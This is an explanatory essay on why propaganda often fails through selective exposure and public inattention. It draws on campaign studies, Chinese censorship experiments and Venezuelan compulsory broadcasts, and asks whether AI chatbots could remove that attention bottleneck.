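# Selective exposure and limited attention as limits on propaganda, and whether AI removes them

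## The steps between a propaganda message and a changed mind

Propaganda is organised communication that a government, party or other group uses to try to move public opinion in a direction that suits the sender, usually by selecting, slanting or inventing what people hear. Governments have spent heavily on it, and much of it has had little visible effect. People may not have believed it, or they may never have taken it in.

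A propaganda message can fail because people don't hear it or because they don't believe it. Opinion stays the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better argument or a more trusted speaker may help if people disbelieve the message, but if nobody heard it, it first needs an audience. People choose sources that fit their views or tastes and avoid others, which researchers call selective exposure. They also have limited attention, with too little time and interest to take in most of what is available, whatever its slant. Either can keep a person from encountering a message that would have persuaded them.

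Conversational AI has made this question more important. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A channel with such a large and willing audience could matter a great deal if propaganda failed mainly because few people heard it, but the size of the audience matters less if people heard it and remained unconvinced.

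Persuasion is a narrower idea than propaganda. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) adopts a definition of persuasion as a "successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication" in which the person influenced keeps some freedom. Propaganda is an attempt to influence people, so its volume is not evidence that it persuaded anyone. Under this definition, a person who repeats a slogan under threat has not been persuaded. Druckman also notes that Joseph Klapper's 1960 review of the early research, which included the first election campaign studies, found that mass communication had minimal effects and discouraged others from studying them.

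### From availability to persistence

When a minister defends a farm policy in a radio talk, the talk is available to any household that has a working receiver, a signal and a knowledge of the language. Exposure requires that the set is on and tuned to the right station, so that somebody could notice the talk. Attention requires that somebody takes in at least part of it, rather than leaving it playing in the background. The talk's reach is the number of people who are both exposed and attentive. Acceptance means that a listener's view moves towards the minister's, and persistence means that the new view is still there weeks or months later.

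The psychologist William McGuire proposed the best-known version of this chain. *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a survey of advertising models, lists his six stages from 1969 as presentation, attention, comprehension, yielding (acceptance), retention and behaviour. Comprehension is separate from attention because a person can listen closely and still misunderstand. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of those remaining passed each one, fewer than 2 in 100 people would complete all six.

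McGuire later extended the list to twelve steps, according to The Communication Initiative's outline of the approach. The outline adds that any feature of a message, such as an appeal to fear, can help at one step and hurt at another. For example, a lurid poster may get passers-by to look but fail to persuade them because it seems ridiculous.

Political scientists mostly use a shorter chain. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) describes opinion change in two steps: a citizen receives a political communication, then accepts or rejects it. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller 1992) added a third step, in which people answering a survey draw on whatever considerations are in their minds at the time. The three steps give the model its name, Receive-Accept-Sample, or RAS. "Receive" covers both exposure and comprehension, so the model combines two things a propagandist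 would have to achieve separately, getting people to switch on the radio and getting them to understand the talk.

Even when someone receives a message and accepts it, the change in their view may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems argue for policy positions in text conversations with British participants, then questioned many of the same people again five to ten months later. The average effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. For ordinary media, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues found in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week.

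### Multiplying the shares

Leaving persistence aside, the chain gives a simple formula:

people persuaded = population × share able to receive × share tuned in × share attending × share persuaded among those attending

Each share is a fraction of the people who passed the step before. Suppose that a government wants to persuade 10 million people of a view they do not yet hold. Six in ten can receive its broadcasts (6 million), three in ten of those tune in (1.8 million), half of those pay attention (900,000), and the broadcast persuades 2 in 100 of the attentive (18,000). These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare remedies.

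| Change to the example | People persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 18,000 |
| Share persuaded doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04 | 36,000 |
| Share tuned in doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 36,000 |
| Everyone can receive, tunes in and attends | 200,000 |
| Everyone who attends is persuaded | 900,000 |

A bottleneck is the step that, when eased, raises the final effect the most. Doubling any one of the shares doubles the result, so the smallest share is not necessarily the bottleneck. The share persuaded, at 0.02, has by far the most room to grow in theory, yet no known broadcast converts everyone who listens to it. The bottleneck depends on how far each share can move in practice, which has to be determined from evidence, not from the formula.

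Researchers also work backwards from an observed change in behaviour to estimate how persuasive a message was. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow proposed a "persuasion rate" for this purpose. It is the difference in outcome between treated and untreated groups, divided by the difference in their exposure and corrected for people who would have acted that way anyway. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric and its effect on donations, shows how much the rate depends on the exposure figure. If the rhetoric reached its whole potential audience, the effect on donations implies a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent; if it reached only a tenth of that audience, the rate is about 9.45 percent. A small total effect can therefore come from a weak message that everybody heard or a fairly strong one that hardly anybody heard. Researchers need a separate measure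 of reach to tell which of these explains a propaganda campaign's failure.

### When the missing audience is different

The table's figure of 200,000 assumes that the 9.1 million people who missed the broadcast would respond exactly like the 900,000 who attended to it, which is probably false. Some people tune out because they dislike the government, and they would be harder to persuade. Others tune out because they find politics dull. They have no firm opinions, so they might be easier to persuade.

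The total depends heavily on how the broadcast would affect the people who had missed it. If it would persuade 5 in 1,000 of them, reaching them all brings the total to 63,500. If it would persuade 40 in 1,000, the total is 382,000. But if it would move a net 2 in 1,000 of them away from the government's view, the losses would cancel the original gain of 18,000.

The evidence on this point is mixed. *Media Measurement Matters* compared ways of identifying who would choose which news source. When it sorted people by stated preference, partisan outlets appeared able to persuade people from the other side. When it sorted them by revealed preference, partisan media changed attitudes little among people with more polarised media diets, and the effects came mainly from outlets those people already agreed with. By contrast, Druckman reports Alexander Coppock's finding that political persuasion often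 occurs "in parallel": people of different parties, ages and levels of education move in the same direction by about the same amount. If that also held for people who tune out, 200,000 would be a fair estimate. But survey experiments recruit people who agree to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never opt into a political conversation may respond differently.

Zaller's model gives a more systematic reason why the share persuaded should change with the audience. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, sets out the two relevant axioms. The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Political awareness therefore raises reception and, for unwelcome messages, lowers acceptance. The chance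 of a change of mind is the product of the two, and it can be highest in the middle. Some invented numbers for people whose predispositions run against a message:

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of changing | Chance of changing if everyone receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
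| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

When some people miss the message, as usually happens, moderately aware people shift their opinions most. The least aware hear little, though they would believe much of what they heard, while the most aware hear nearly everything and recognise it as the other side's case. If everyone receives the message, the least aware shift most by a wide margin.

Zaller found versions of both patterns in American politics. According to Brown's summary of *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the least aware people are the easiest to influence when information is very intense, as in presidential elections. The moderately aware move most when messages are moderately intense and partisan loyalties matter, as in contested House races. The most aware can be the easiest to move when they have no partisan reason to resist or little access to opposing information, as in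 the early stages of the Vietnam War. Inattention therefore gives the most protection to people who have few other defenses, and a channel that overcame it would make the audience both larger and less resistant.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, maintains that the core of his model is sound but that his book neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Propaganda against views like these may achieve very little even if it reaches more people. Zaller also discusses Gabriel Lenz's finding that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight when they vote. Some of the opinion change that surveys record may therefore be lip service.

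### Why exposure may matter more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has made the most direct case that audience size is what limits persuasion today. His 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* starts from the same multiplication, in which the effect of a piece of content is its persuasiveness per person times the number of people who see it. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times the usual audience, but even a very persuasive message seldom beats an average one by nearly that much. Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 2 percent of them, or 20. A post three times as persuasive would persuade 60, while a post of ordinary quality that reached 100,000 people would persuade 2,000.

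Experiments support the claim that persuasiveness varies within a narrow range. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, found in two large experiments that video made people more likely than text did to believe that an event had taken place, but had a much smaller advantage in persuading them. The widest gap that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on political attitudes was between AI systems and randomly chosen laypeople. Laypeople moved their partners by 4.7 points and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that, making it about 2.7 times as persuasive. That is a large difference for persuasion research, but it is small compared with the difference in reach between a post that a few hundred people see and one that a few million see.

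Most experiments cannot detect the exposure problem because their participants are already receiving the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all earlier studies of AI persuasion tested only acceptance, with participants who did not need to be persuaded to listen. It estimates that chatbots persuade voters at somewhat lower cost than ordinary campaigning but are harder to scale. Tappin's later essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, calls winning people's attention "the larger bottleneck". Far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot for five or ten minutes than to sit through a 30-second advertisement.

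Tappin's argument holds best when exposure and persuasiveness are independent, and sometimes they are not. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, Tucker (2012) found that online advertisements were on average 10 percent less persuasive for every million views they received, although those that also drew comments did not show this decline. Even at that rate, an advertisement with five million views would persuade around three times as many people as one with a million, so the finding weakens Tappin's argument but does not overturn it.

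Repeating a message can turn some people against it. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers showed 845 people repeated messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and hard to follow, and became less likely to support measures against climate change.

The number of views can also exceed the number of people reached. Kim and Carlson (2026), in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms*, traced the American channel's audience across television, its website and four social media platforms. Direct engagement was limited and highly concentrated on each. About half of the channel's consumers used more than one platform, so adding up the platforms' audiences would count many of the same enthusiasts more than once.

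Reaching the same person repeatedly may still matter, but the evidence is thin. Cunningham (2023), in *The Paradox of Small Effects*, observes that a single campaign advertisement is a tiny part of anyone's lifetime exposure to political communication, so one could have a negligible effect even if all of them together have a large one. Baum and colleagues concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect this cumulative effect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, offers weak evidence that both trust and volume can persuade. In exploratory analyses, creators who seldom discussed politics were more persuasive per video, apparently because followers trusted them, while mostly political creators made up for lower trust with volume.

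A sender also may not be able to change a factor much just because it varies widely. Some posts reach a hundred times more people than others, but that does not mean a propagandist can multiply an audience by a hundred at will. A regime that already owns every station may be able to do little more to make its messages available, and its remaining problem is getting people to listen.

### What removing the bottleneck would have to mean

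A new channel removes the bottleneck only if people who used to miss a political message now take it in and enough of them accept it. The number of users does not establish either. The channel's effect must also be measured against what people would otherwise have read or heard, as Tappin insists for AI chatbots generally. A slanted answer that replaces an equally slanted newspaper article adds nothing overall. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news even when AI is widely used, though it singles out state control over AI development as a way for regimes to build their preferred narratives into the technology.

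The formula shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the imaginary government has a popular app instead of a radio station. Nine in ten of the 10 million people can get it, and nine in ten of those use it, far more than ever listened to the broadcasts. But if only 1 user in 100 ever reads a slanted political answer, because the rest want recipes, translations and help with spreadsheets, the app changes 1,620 minds at the old rate of persuasion, compared with the radio's 18,000. To match the radio, about one user in nine would have to read slanted political content.

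## Avoiding disagreeable messages and ignoring politics

People who avoid a message they dislike and people who ignore politics look the same to the sender, because both are missing from the audience. Researchers have often called both behaviours selective exposure.

One way to distinguish people who avoid disagreeable messages from people who ignore politics is to imagine the slant reversed. If a government station began supporting the opposition, listeners who had been avoiding the government's message would come back, while those who found politics dull would still stay away. Venezuelan viewers who switched to cable during their president's compulsory broadcasts could have done so for either reason.

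### The campaign studies of the 1940s

The classic evidence on avoidance comes from *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of the 1940 American presidential election by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet. A research team stayed in Erie County, Ohio, from May to November and interviewed a panel of about 600 residents every month. Because the team questioned the same people each time, it could see who changed their minds and what they had read and heard beforehand.

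Only 11 of the 396 panel members who named a party in October voted for the other one in November. Even people who started out undecided were fairly predictable. The team scored everyone on economic status, religion and place of residence, which all went with party choice. Prosperous Protestant farmers leaned Republican, and poorer Catholics in the town of Sandusky leaned Democratic. Among people who made up their minds during the campaign, about two-thirds of those with Republican traits and three-quarters of those with Democratic traits settled on the party their traits suggested.

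The team then looked at people who were still undecided in August. It classified every speech, magazine article and newspaper story these people remembered by the party it favoured. Among those with Democratic traits, three times as many had taken in mostly Democratic material as mostly Republican material, even though they had not yet consciously chosen a side.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues offered two explanations. Past experience may have made people readier to notice some arguments than others. Their surroundings also exposed them more to one side, without their having to avoid the other. A farmer read farm papers, which happened to be mostly Republican, and a worker in town heard colleagues who favoured the Democrats.

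The panel's interest in the election also grew during the campaign. Between May and October, the share with a strong interest rose from 28 to 38 percent, and the share with none fell from 13 to 7 percent. Among people who were moderately interested in August, 21 percent of those who then read and heard more than average about the campaign became highly interested by October, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Some of them may have been growing more interested anyway, but the figures suggest that an intense enough campaign can get part of an indifferent audience to pay attention.

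The American survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley were less hopeful. In *Some Reasons Why Information Campaigns Fail* (1947), they used national surveys to explain why heavy publicity so often left the public uninformed. They found a hard core of "chronic know-nothings" who knew little about any issue. Interested people learned the most. People also looked for information that suited their existing attitudes, interpreted the same facts differently, and could learn new facts without changing their opinions. Of these five obstacles, the first two are forms of indifference, only the third is avoidance, and the last two arise after the message has got through.

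The sociologist Joseph Klapper (1957) combined the early findings into a general account in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*. He reported that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a similar study of Elmira, New York, in 1948. He argued that people's predispositions, together with their selective exposure, perception and memory, act as "a kind of protective net". Families and friends strengthen it, since people tend to belong to groups that share their opinions and have reasons to stay in good standing with them. Klapper expected the media to change minds mainly when these influences were absent or themselves favoured change.

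The ten-to-one figure is weaker evidence for the net than it seems. Klapper counted unchanged opinions as reinforced, so a voter who ignored the whole campaign would count the same as one whose opinion a dozen speeches had strengthened. His summary also concerned places where the media carried both sides of an issue, whereas people with only one station cannot choose one they agree with.

### One-sided audiences without avoidance

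Sears and Freedman (1967) questioned whether people have any psychological preference for information that supports their views. They agreed that audiences were often one-sided, but thought that education, religion, race and the material easily available to people might explain why. They called this "de facto" selectivity.

Laboratory results gave reviewers good reason to doubt the selective exposure hypothesis. Only 3 of the 14 published laboratory studies they had reviewed supported it, according to *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis* (Soley, 1981). The other 11 found no preference, mixed results or a preference for opposing information.

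Sears and Freedman's best-known example was a long television broadcast by a Republican senator before a 1958 election. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to watch it. Sears and Freedman pointed out that this need not mean Democrats avoided it, because Republicans were on average better educated, and educated people watched more public affairs programmes of every kind.

Differences in education alone could give a broadcast a partisan audience. Suppose a town has 1,000 Republicans, 70 percent of them well educated, and 1,000 Democrats, 20 percent of them well educated. A political broadcast by either party draws 40 percent of the well-educated people and 10 percent of the others. A Republican broadcast would then draw 310 Republicans and 160 Democrats, almost two to one, though nobody has avoided a message they disagree with. A Democratic broadcast would help tell the two explanations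 apart. It would draw the same 310 Republicans and 160 Democrats if education explains the audience, but more Democrats than Republicans if avoidance does.

How a propagandist would respond depends on why people miss a message. Another channel might reach those who miss it because of where they live or what they read, but people who are avoiding it will probably avoid it there too.

Later researchers tried to rule out the alternative explanations. Soley describes a 1961 field experiment in which Guido Stempel arranged for a student newspaper to give equal coverage to rival candidates in a campus election. The readers were all students, so education could hardly explain their choices. Thirty-one percent read more about the candidate they preferred and 1 percent read more about the opponent, but the remaining two-thirds read equally about both. Charles Atkin re-examined several field studies,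 including the one in Erie County, and still found selective exposure after allowing for how much material of each kind was available.

Other evidence was thinner. In 1972, researchers sent registered Democrats and Republicans envelopes that appeared to come from supporters of either George McGovern or Richard Nixon, each with a reply card inside. People returned the card almost twice as often when the sender supported their own party's candidate, but only 37 of the 202 cards came back.

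Soley also stressed that failing to approach a message is different from avoiding it. A person may pick up a familiar, agreeable pamphlet without wanting to avoid the disagreeable one beside it. In *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, Repetto (2023) describes social segregation and people's own selectivity as working together to keep their political views consistent.

### How strongly people prefer agreeable information

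*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) was the first meta-analysis of selective exposure. It combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, a person stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose from a list of articles, half of which supported it.

People preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a moderate effect. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.92, so a person choosing between two articles on opposite sides would pick the agreeable one about 66% of the time. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for other results.

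| Studies or conditions | Preference for agreeable information (d) | Agreeable choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 66 |
| Political issues | 0.46 | 70 |
| Issues tied to a person's lasting values | 0.51 | 72 |
| Issues not tied to such values | 0.24 | 61 |
| Articles from inexpert sources | about 0 | 50 |
| Disagreeable articles more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33 |

Sears and Freedman were therefore wrong to doubt the preference existed, but right that it was far from universal. The preference was the same size in laboratory and field studies. It was weaker among people who felt confident in their views (0.23) than among those who did not (0.45), perhaps because confident people find disagreement less threatening. It reversed when people needed the other side's arguments, for instance to prepare for a debate, but only 11 of the 300 groups of participants were in that position.

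People had no particular wish to avoid a weak case against their views when it came from an inexpert source. So if they ignore clumsy propaganda, such as a tedious party newspaper, it may be more because it is dull than because they disagree with its politics.

Two features of these studies limit what we can learn from them about propaganda. University students made up 84 percent of the groups, and nearly all the studies came from North America or Germany. The participants also had to choose among articles on the issue being studied, whereas at home they could have ignored politics and watched something else, such as football.

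Records of what people do online avoid this second problem. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured how conservative the audiences of American news sites were. The average conservative visited sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative, compared with 53.1 percent for the average liberal, a gap of only 7.5 points. Both groups got much of their news from the same large outlets.

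In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Andrew Guess (2021) used Americans' browsing histories to score each person's media diet from left to right. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65 percent in 2015 and about 50 percent in 2016. A small group of partisans accounted for much of the traffic to slanted sites. In *Quantifying Partisan News Diets in Web and TV Audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 17 percent of Americans had a politically segregated news diet on television, compared with about 4 percent online.

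These figures show that most Americans have not cut themselves off from the other side, though they measure psychological preference less directly than an experiment does. Audiences may overlap because people in both parties use the same convenient news portal, and a divided audience may reflect habit or what news is available locally, as Sears and Freedman warned.

People have more often ignored politics than avoided messages they disagree with. *Non-News Websites Expose People to More Political Content Than News Websites* (Wojcieszak, Menchen-Trevino and colleagues, 2023) combined surveys of 7,266 people in the United States, Poland and the Netherlands with records of over 106 million web visits. News sites received 3.4 percent of the visits. The share of those news visits that went to political news ranged from 14 percent in the Netherlands to 36 percent in the United States, so political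 news accounted for roughly one visit in a hundred, or fewer. People saw more political content on other sites, which they had opened for other reasons.

A rough comparison suggests that indifference to politics reduces a propagandist's audience more than avoidance of disagreeable messages does. In the political studies that Hart and colleagues combined, opponents would choose the disagreeable article about 30 times in 100, compared with 50 for a person with no preference, so avoidance cuts their exposure by about two-fifths. Indifference can remove nearly all exposure. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts choices of article and the second counts web visits, but the difference is large.

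### People who ignore politics whatever its slant

The best-known demonstration of indifference comes from Cincinnati. For six months in 1947 and 1948, local organisations tried to teach the city about the new United Nations. They handed out almost 60,000 pieces of literature and sent speakers to clubs, while one radio station broadcast up to 150 short announcements a week. Shirley Star and Helen Hughes's *Report on an Educational Campaign* (1950) reports on surveys taken before and after the campaign. The share of people who did not know the UN's main purpose had fallen from 30 to 28 percent.

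The first survey had identified groups who most needed the information, and the researchers had advised the organisers to concentrate on them, but the campaign mostly reached other people. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) reports that the audience tended to be younger, male and better educated, while older and less educated people virtually ignored the campaign.

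Indifference explains the failure of the Cincinnati campaign at least as well as selective exposure does. Scholars have cited the campaign as a case of selective exposure because people who took an interest in the United Nations also tended to favour it. But the first survey found that interested people welcomed information even if they knew little, while well-informed people who lacked interest paid little attention. The campaign could therefore have failed even if few residents disliked the United Nations.

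Educational broadcasters had already faced the same difficulty. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) describes how Lazarsfeld studied educational radio in the late 1930s for the Rockefeller Foundation, which hoped to show the commercial networks that serious programmes had a large, neglected audience. He found that most of the listeners were already educated, while the less educated listeners whom the broadcasters wanted to reach chose the lightest entertainment instead.

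If attentive people take in most of any new information, more publicity can widen the gap in knowledge between them and everyone else. Tichenor and colleagues called this the knowledge gap hypothesis. They showed that the share of college-educated Americans who expected a person to reach the moon rose from under 20 percent in 1949 to over 80 percent in 1965. Among people with only a grade-school education, the share reached 38 percent.

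They also compared two towns in 1959, one of which had lost its newspapers to a strike a week earlier. On an 11-question test of current events, college-educated people scored 1.08 points higher than people with a high-school education in the town that still had a paper, but only 0.44 points higher in the town without one. The towns differed in other ways, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike, so this comparison is only suggestive.

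### When a message is worth the time

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that ignoring politics can be a sensible choice, because learning enough to vote well takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election. Downs's successors called this rational ignorance. Economists later developed the broader idea of rational inattention, in which people have a limited capacity to process information and use that capacity where it benefits them most.

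A simple version of the rule is that a person attends to a message when

chance it improves a decision × gain from the better decision + enjoyment > time needed × value of that time

If a voter values her time at $10 an hour, listening to the minister's half-hour talk on farm policy costs her $5. Suppose the better party's victory would be worth $5,000 to her, her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the election, and the talk has one chance in ten of correcting her choice. The talk is then worth $5,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 to her as a voter, or one-twentieth of a cent. Unless she would enjoy it, she should do something else.

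Now suppose she owns a farm and the minister will announce the deadline for a $400 subsidy. If she would otherwise have a one in ten chance of missing it, the talk is worth $40 to her and she should listen. The talk is now useful for a decision she controls, even though its politics have not changed.

The formula also helps separate the two mechanisms. Indifference comes from the first part, which is close to zero for most political information whatever its slant. Avoidance comes from the enjoyment term, which depends on which side the message favours and becomes negative when listening is irritating. A firm opponent of the government might need the subsidy enough to listen to the minister anyway, which fits the finding by Hart and colleagues that usefulness can outweigh dislike.

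Downs's argument better explains why people ignore politics than why anyone follows it. Millions of people read far more political news than could ever improve their vote, so they must enjoy it, feel a duty to keep up or want something to talk about. The rule also assumes that people can judge what a message is worth before hearing it. They often have to guess, and someone who has never read an independent newspaper may guess badly.

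### More channels and more ways to leave

Whether people watch the news depends partly on what else they could be watching. In the 1960s most American viewers had three national networks, which all showed the news in the early evening. Anyone who wanted to watch television at that hour saw the news, even if it didn't interest them. Cable television and then the internet let those people choose something else.

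The political scientist Markus Prior tested the effects of greater media choice in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005). He surveyed 2,358 Americans and measured how strongly each preferred entertainment to news. This preference was a better predictor of political knowledge and voting among people with cable and internet access than among people with few choices. With more choice, people who liked news learned more about politics and became more likely to vote, while the opposite happened to people who preferred entertainment. Average knowledge and turnout hardly changed because the two effects offset each other.

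People choose whether to pay for cable, so a survey cannot prove that cable caused the whole difference. But the pattern is hard to explain as avoidance of disagreeable views, because the entertainment fans Prior studied were leaving news of every slant.

Prior's work also gives a reason to distrust what people report about their own attention. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (2009), he compared survey answers with audience figures from devices attached to television sets. On average, the surveys overstated the audience for network news about threefold, and the exaggeration was greatest among young adults. A regime that asks citizens whether they watch the evening bulletin may get even more exaggerated figures, since some of them will be afraid to say no.

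### How inattention protects regimes

Inattention hinders propaganda, but it also hinders anyone trying to contradict the propaganda. People who skip the state news because politics bores them are unlikely to search for a banned newspaper.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in China, where a system of blocks known as the Great Firewall keeps most people from foreign news sites. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) describes their 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some students received free access to a tool that bypassed the blocks. Others received the tool and several months of encouragement to read foreign news, through newsletters and quizzes with small rewards. Two comparison groups did not get the tool, but one of them received the encouragement.

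Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students who got only the tool never used it, despite repeated reminders, and almost none of the rest spent time on the blocked foreign news sites. Censorship was therefore not the only reason these students had not been reading foreign news.

The students who also received encouragement did start reading foreign news, and they continued after the rewards stopped. They learned about events that the Chinese media had not reported, became less trusting of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and changed their stated plans. Their initial lack of interest was therefore not fixed. Many seem to have underestimated how much they would value the news until they tried it.

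This is unusually clear evidence of where persuasion fails. Both groups with the tool could read the same articles. The articles changed views in the group that had a reason to open them, so attention was the limiting factor. However, the participants were students at selective universities, who might have found foreign journalism easier to read and more believable than other Chinese citizens would. Students passed some of what they learned to their roommates, but too little to inform the many who had not looked for themselves.

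A government can exploit such weak demand. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that Chinese censorship works more by making information inconvenient to find than by making it impossible to find. She calls this friction and compares it to a tax. For example, a page loads slowly, a search leaves out some results, or a reader has to install special software. Anyone determined enough can get through, but most people do not bother.

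The rule for attention shows why a small tax can be enough. If a casual reader expects a foreign article to be worth ten cents and values time at $10 an hour, a one-minute delay costs about 17 cents, so the reader gives up. A dissident who values the article at $20 will hardly notice the delay. Friction therefore separates the few people who are already politically engaged from the many who might have become so. Roberts argues that the government uses fear mainly against prominent critics and journalists, because openly threatening ordinary readers would reveal that it had something to hide.

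Her other mechanism is flooding, in which the authorities produce so much competing material that people lose track of the unwelcome story. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, studied leaked emails from a local propaganda office. They estimated that government workers across China wrote about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary users. Most of the posts praised the country, its history or the party, and they rarely argued with critics. They came in bursts at moments when people might otherwise have organised protests.

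Flooding requires much less from its audience than persuasion does. A post meant to persuade works only if the reader goes through every step from exposure to acceptance, while a post meant to distract works if the reader spends a minute on it or gives up looking for something else. A government that mainly wants people to stay quiet can therefore benefit from public inattention, even when people don't read its newspapers. But inattention makes it harder for a government to get people to believe in a new policy or volunteer for a war.

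The protection weakens when people have their own reason to get past the barriers. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which millions of people on the mainland used to share photographs. William Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that many of these users installed software to get it back. The software also gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked. People who had shown little interest in politics joined Twitter, began following Chinese activists and read blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

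## Compulsory broadcasts and the viewers who switched off

A government with one television station has to compete with all the others for viewers. If it can put the same speech on every channel at once, anyone watching television at that moment is exposed to it. Hugo Chávez, president of Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013, did this hundreds of times. Audience records from two of those years show how many viewers kept watching when there was nothing else on.

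### Venezuela's unannounced broadcasts

Chávez's government could interrupt every broadcast channel, public or private, with a live programme known as a *cadena*, or "chain". He used cadenas to rally supporters, threaten opponents and campaign. By one estimate, there were 1,731 of them between 1999 and June 2008, lasting more than 1,000 hours in total. Cable channels did not have to carry them in 2006 and 2007, the years studied in *The Limits of Propaganda* (Knight and Tribin, 2017).

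The two economists bought audience figures for Venezuela's four largest urban areas from the ratings company AGB Nielsen. The figures give the average share of people watching each programme per minute. They include no minute-by-minute breakdown, so a cadena that everyone watched for half its length would get the same rating as one that half of people watched in full.

RCTV, the oldest station, and Globovisión, a news channel, opposed Chávez. Televen and Venevisión had moderated their tone after 2004, and the state channel VTV supported him. The ratings do not include viewers' politics, but a 2007 survey of 1,510 Venezuelans shows that audiences were divided along political lines. Half of opposition voters named an opposition channel as their main source of news, compared with 16 percent of Chávez voters. Only 2 percent of opposition voters named the state channel, compared with 23 percent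 of Chávez voters.

Cadenas came without warning, which makes a causal reading possible. The 229 cadenas of 2006 and 2007 came on every day of the week and at almost every hour, though most often between 7 and 10 in the evening, and they lasted from less than half an hour to more than four hours. If the government had announced them in advance, its opponents could have left the television off that evening, and the audience would have changed before the speech began. People watching the news beforehand had chosen it, so a sudden difference between channels once the cadena began was probably a response to the cadena.

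### How the choice model works

Knight and Tribin began with a model of a single viewer. When a cadena interrupts the news, changing to another broadcast channel only brings up the same speech, so a viewer without cable can either keep watching or turn the set off. The value of watching depends on how well the content fits the viewer's politics, plus a random element for everything else, such as tiredness or a ringing telephone. Turning the set off has a value of zero. With a standard assumption about the random element, this gives

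chance of staying = e^v ÷ (1 + e^v)

where v is the value of watching. At v = 0 the viewer is equally likely to stay or leave.

Suppose that content from a viewer's own side is worth 0.69 and content from the other side is worth −0.69. Government supporters then stay for a cadena two times in three, and opponents one time in three. The same preferences have already shaped each channel's audience before the speech starts. If the two camps are the same size, opponents outnumber government supporters by four to one among viewers of opposition news, and the reverse is true on the government channel. Moderate news appeals equally to both. For every 100 people watching the news on each channel:

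| Channel | Opponents | Government supporters | Still watching during the cadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Government | 20 | 80 | 60 |

All three channels are showing the same speech. The audiences shrink by different amounts only because different people were watching beforehand.

Cable gives viewers another way to avoid the cadena. Suppose a cable channel is showing opposition news, but changing to it takes some effort, which the model represents as a penalty of 1.39. An opponent's chance of staying with the cadena falls from 33 to 25 percent, while a government supporter's falls only from 67 to 64 percent because government supporters have little interest in the cable channel. The model therefore predicts that cable will widen the gap between opposition and government channels, and that cable audiences will grow during cadenas.

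### What viewers did when a cadena began

Actual audiences changed in the order the model predicts. The table shows the average change when a cadena replaced the news. The percentages are converted from the logarithms Knight and Tribin used.

| Channels | Average change in log rating | Approximate change in audience |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition | −0.35 | −29% |
| Moderate | +0.01 | +1% |
| State (VTV) | +0.19 | +22% |

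Globovisión lost about a third of its audience and RCTV about 15 percent. VTV, the state channel, gained viewers, which does not fit the basic model, in which people can leave but nobody joins. Some Chávez supporters may have turned on VTV when they learned he was speaking, but the ratings cannot show where the extra viewers came from.

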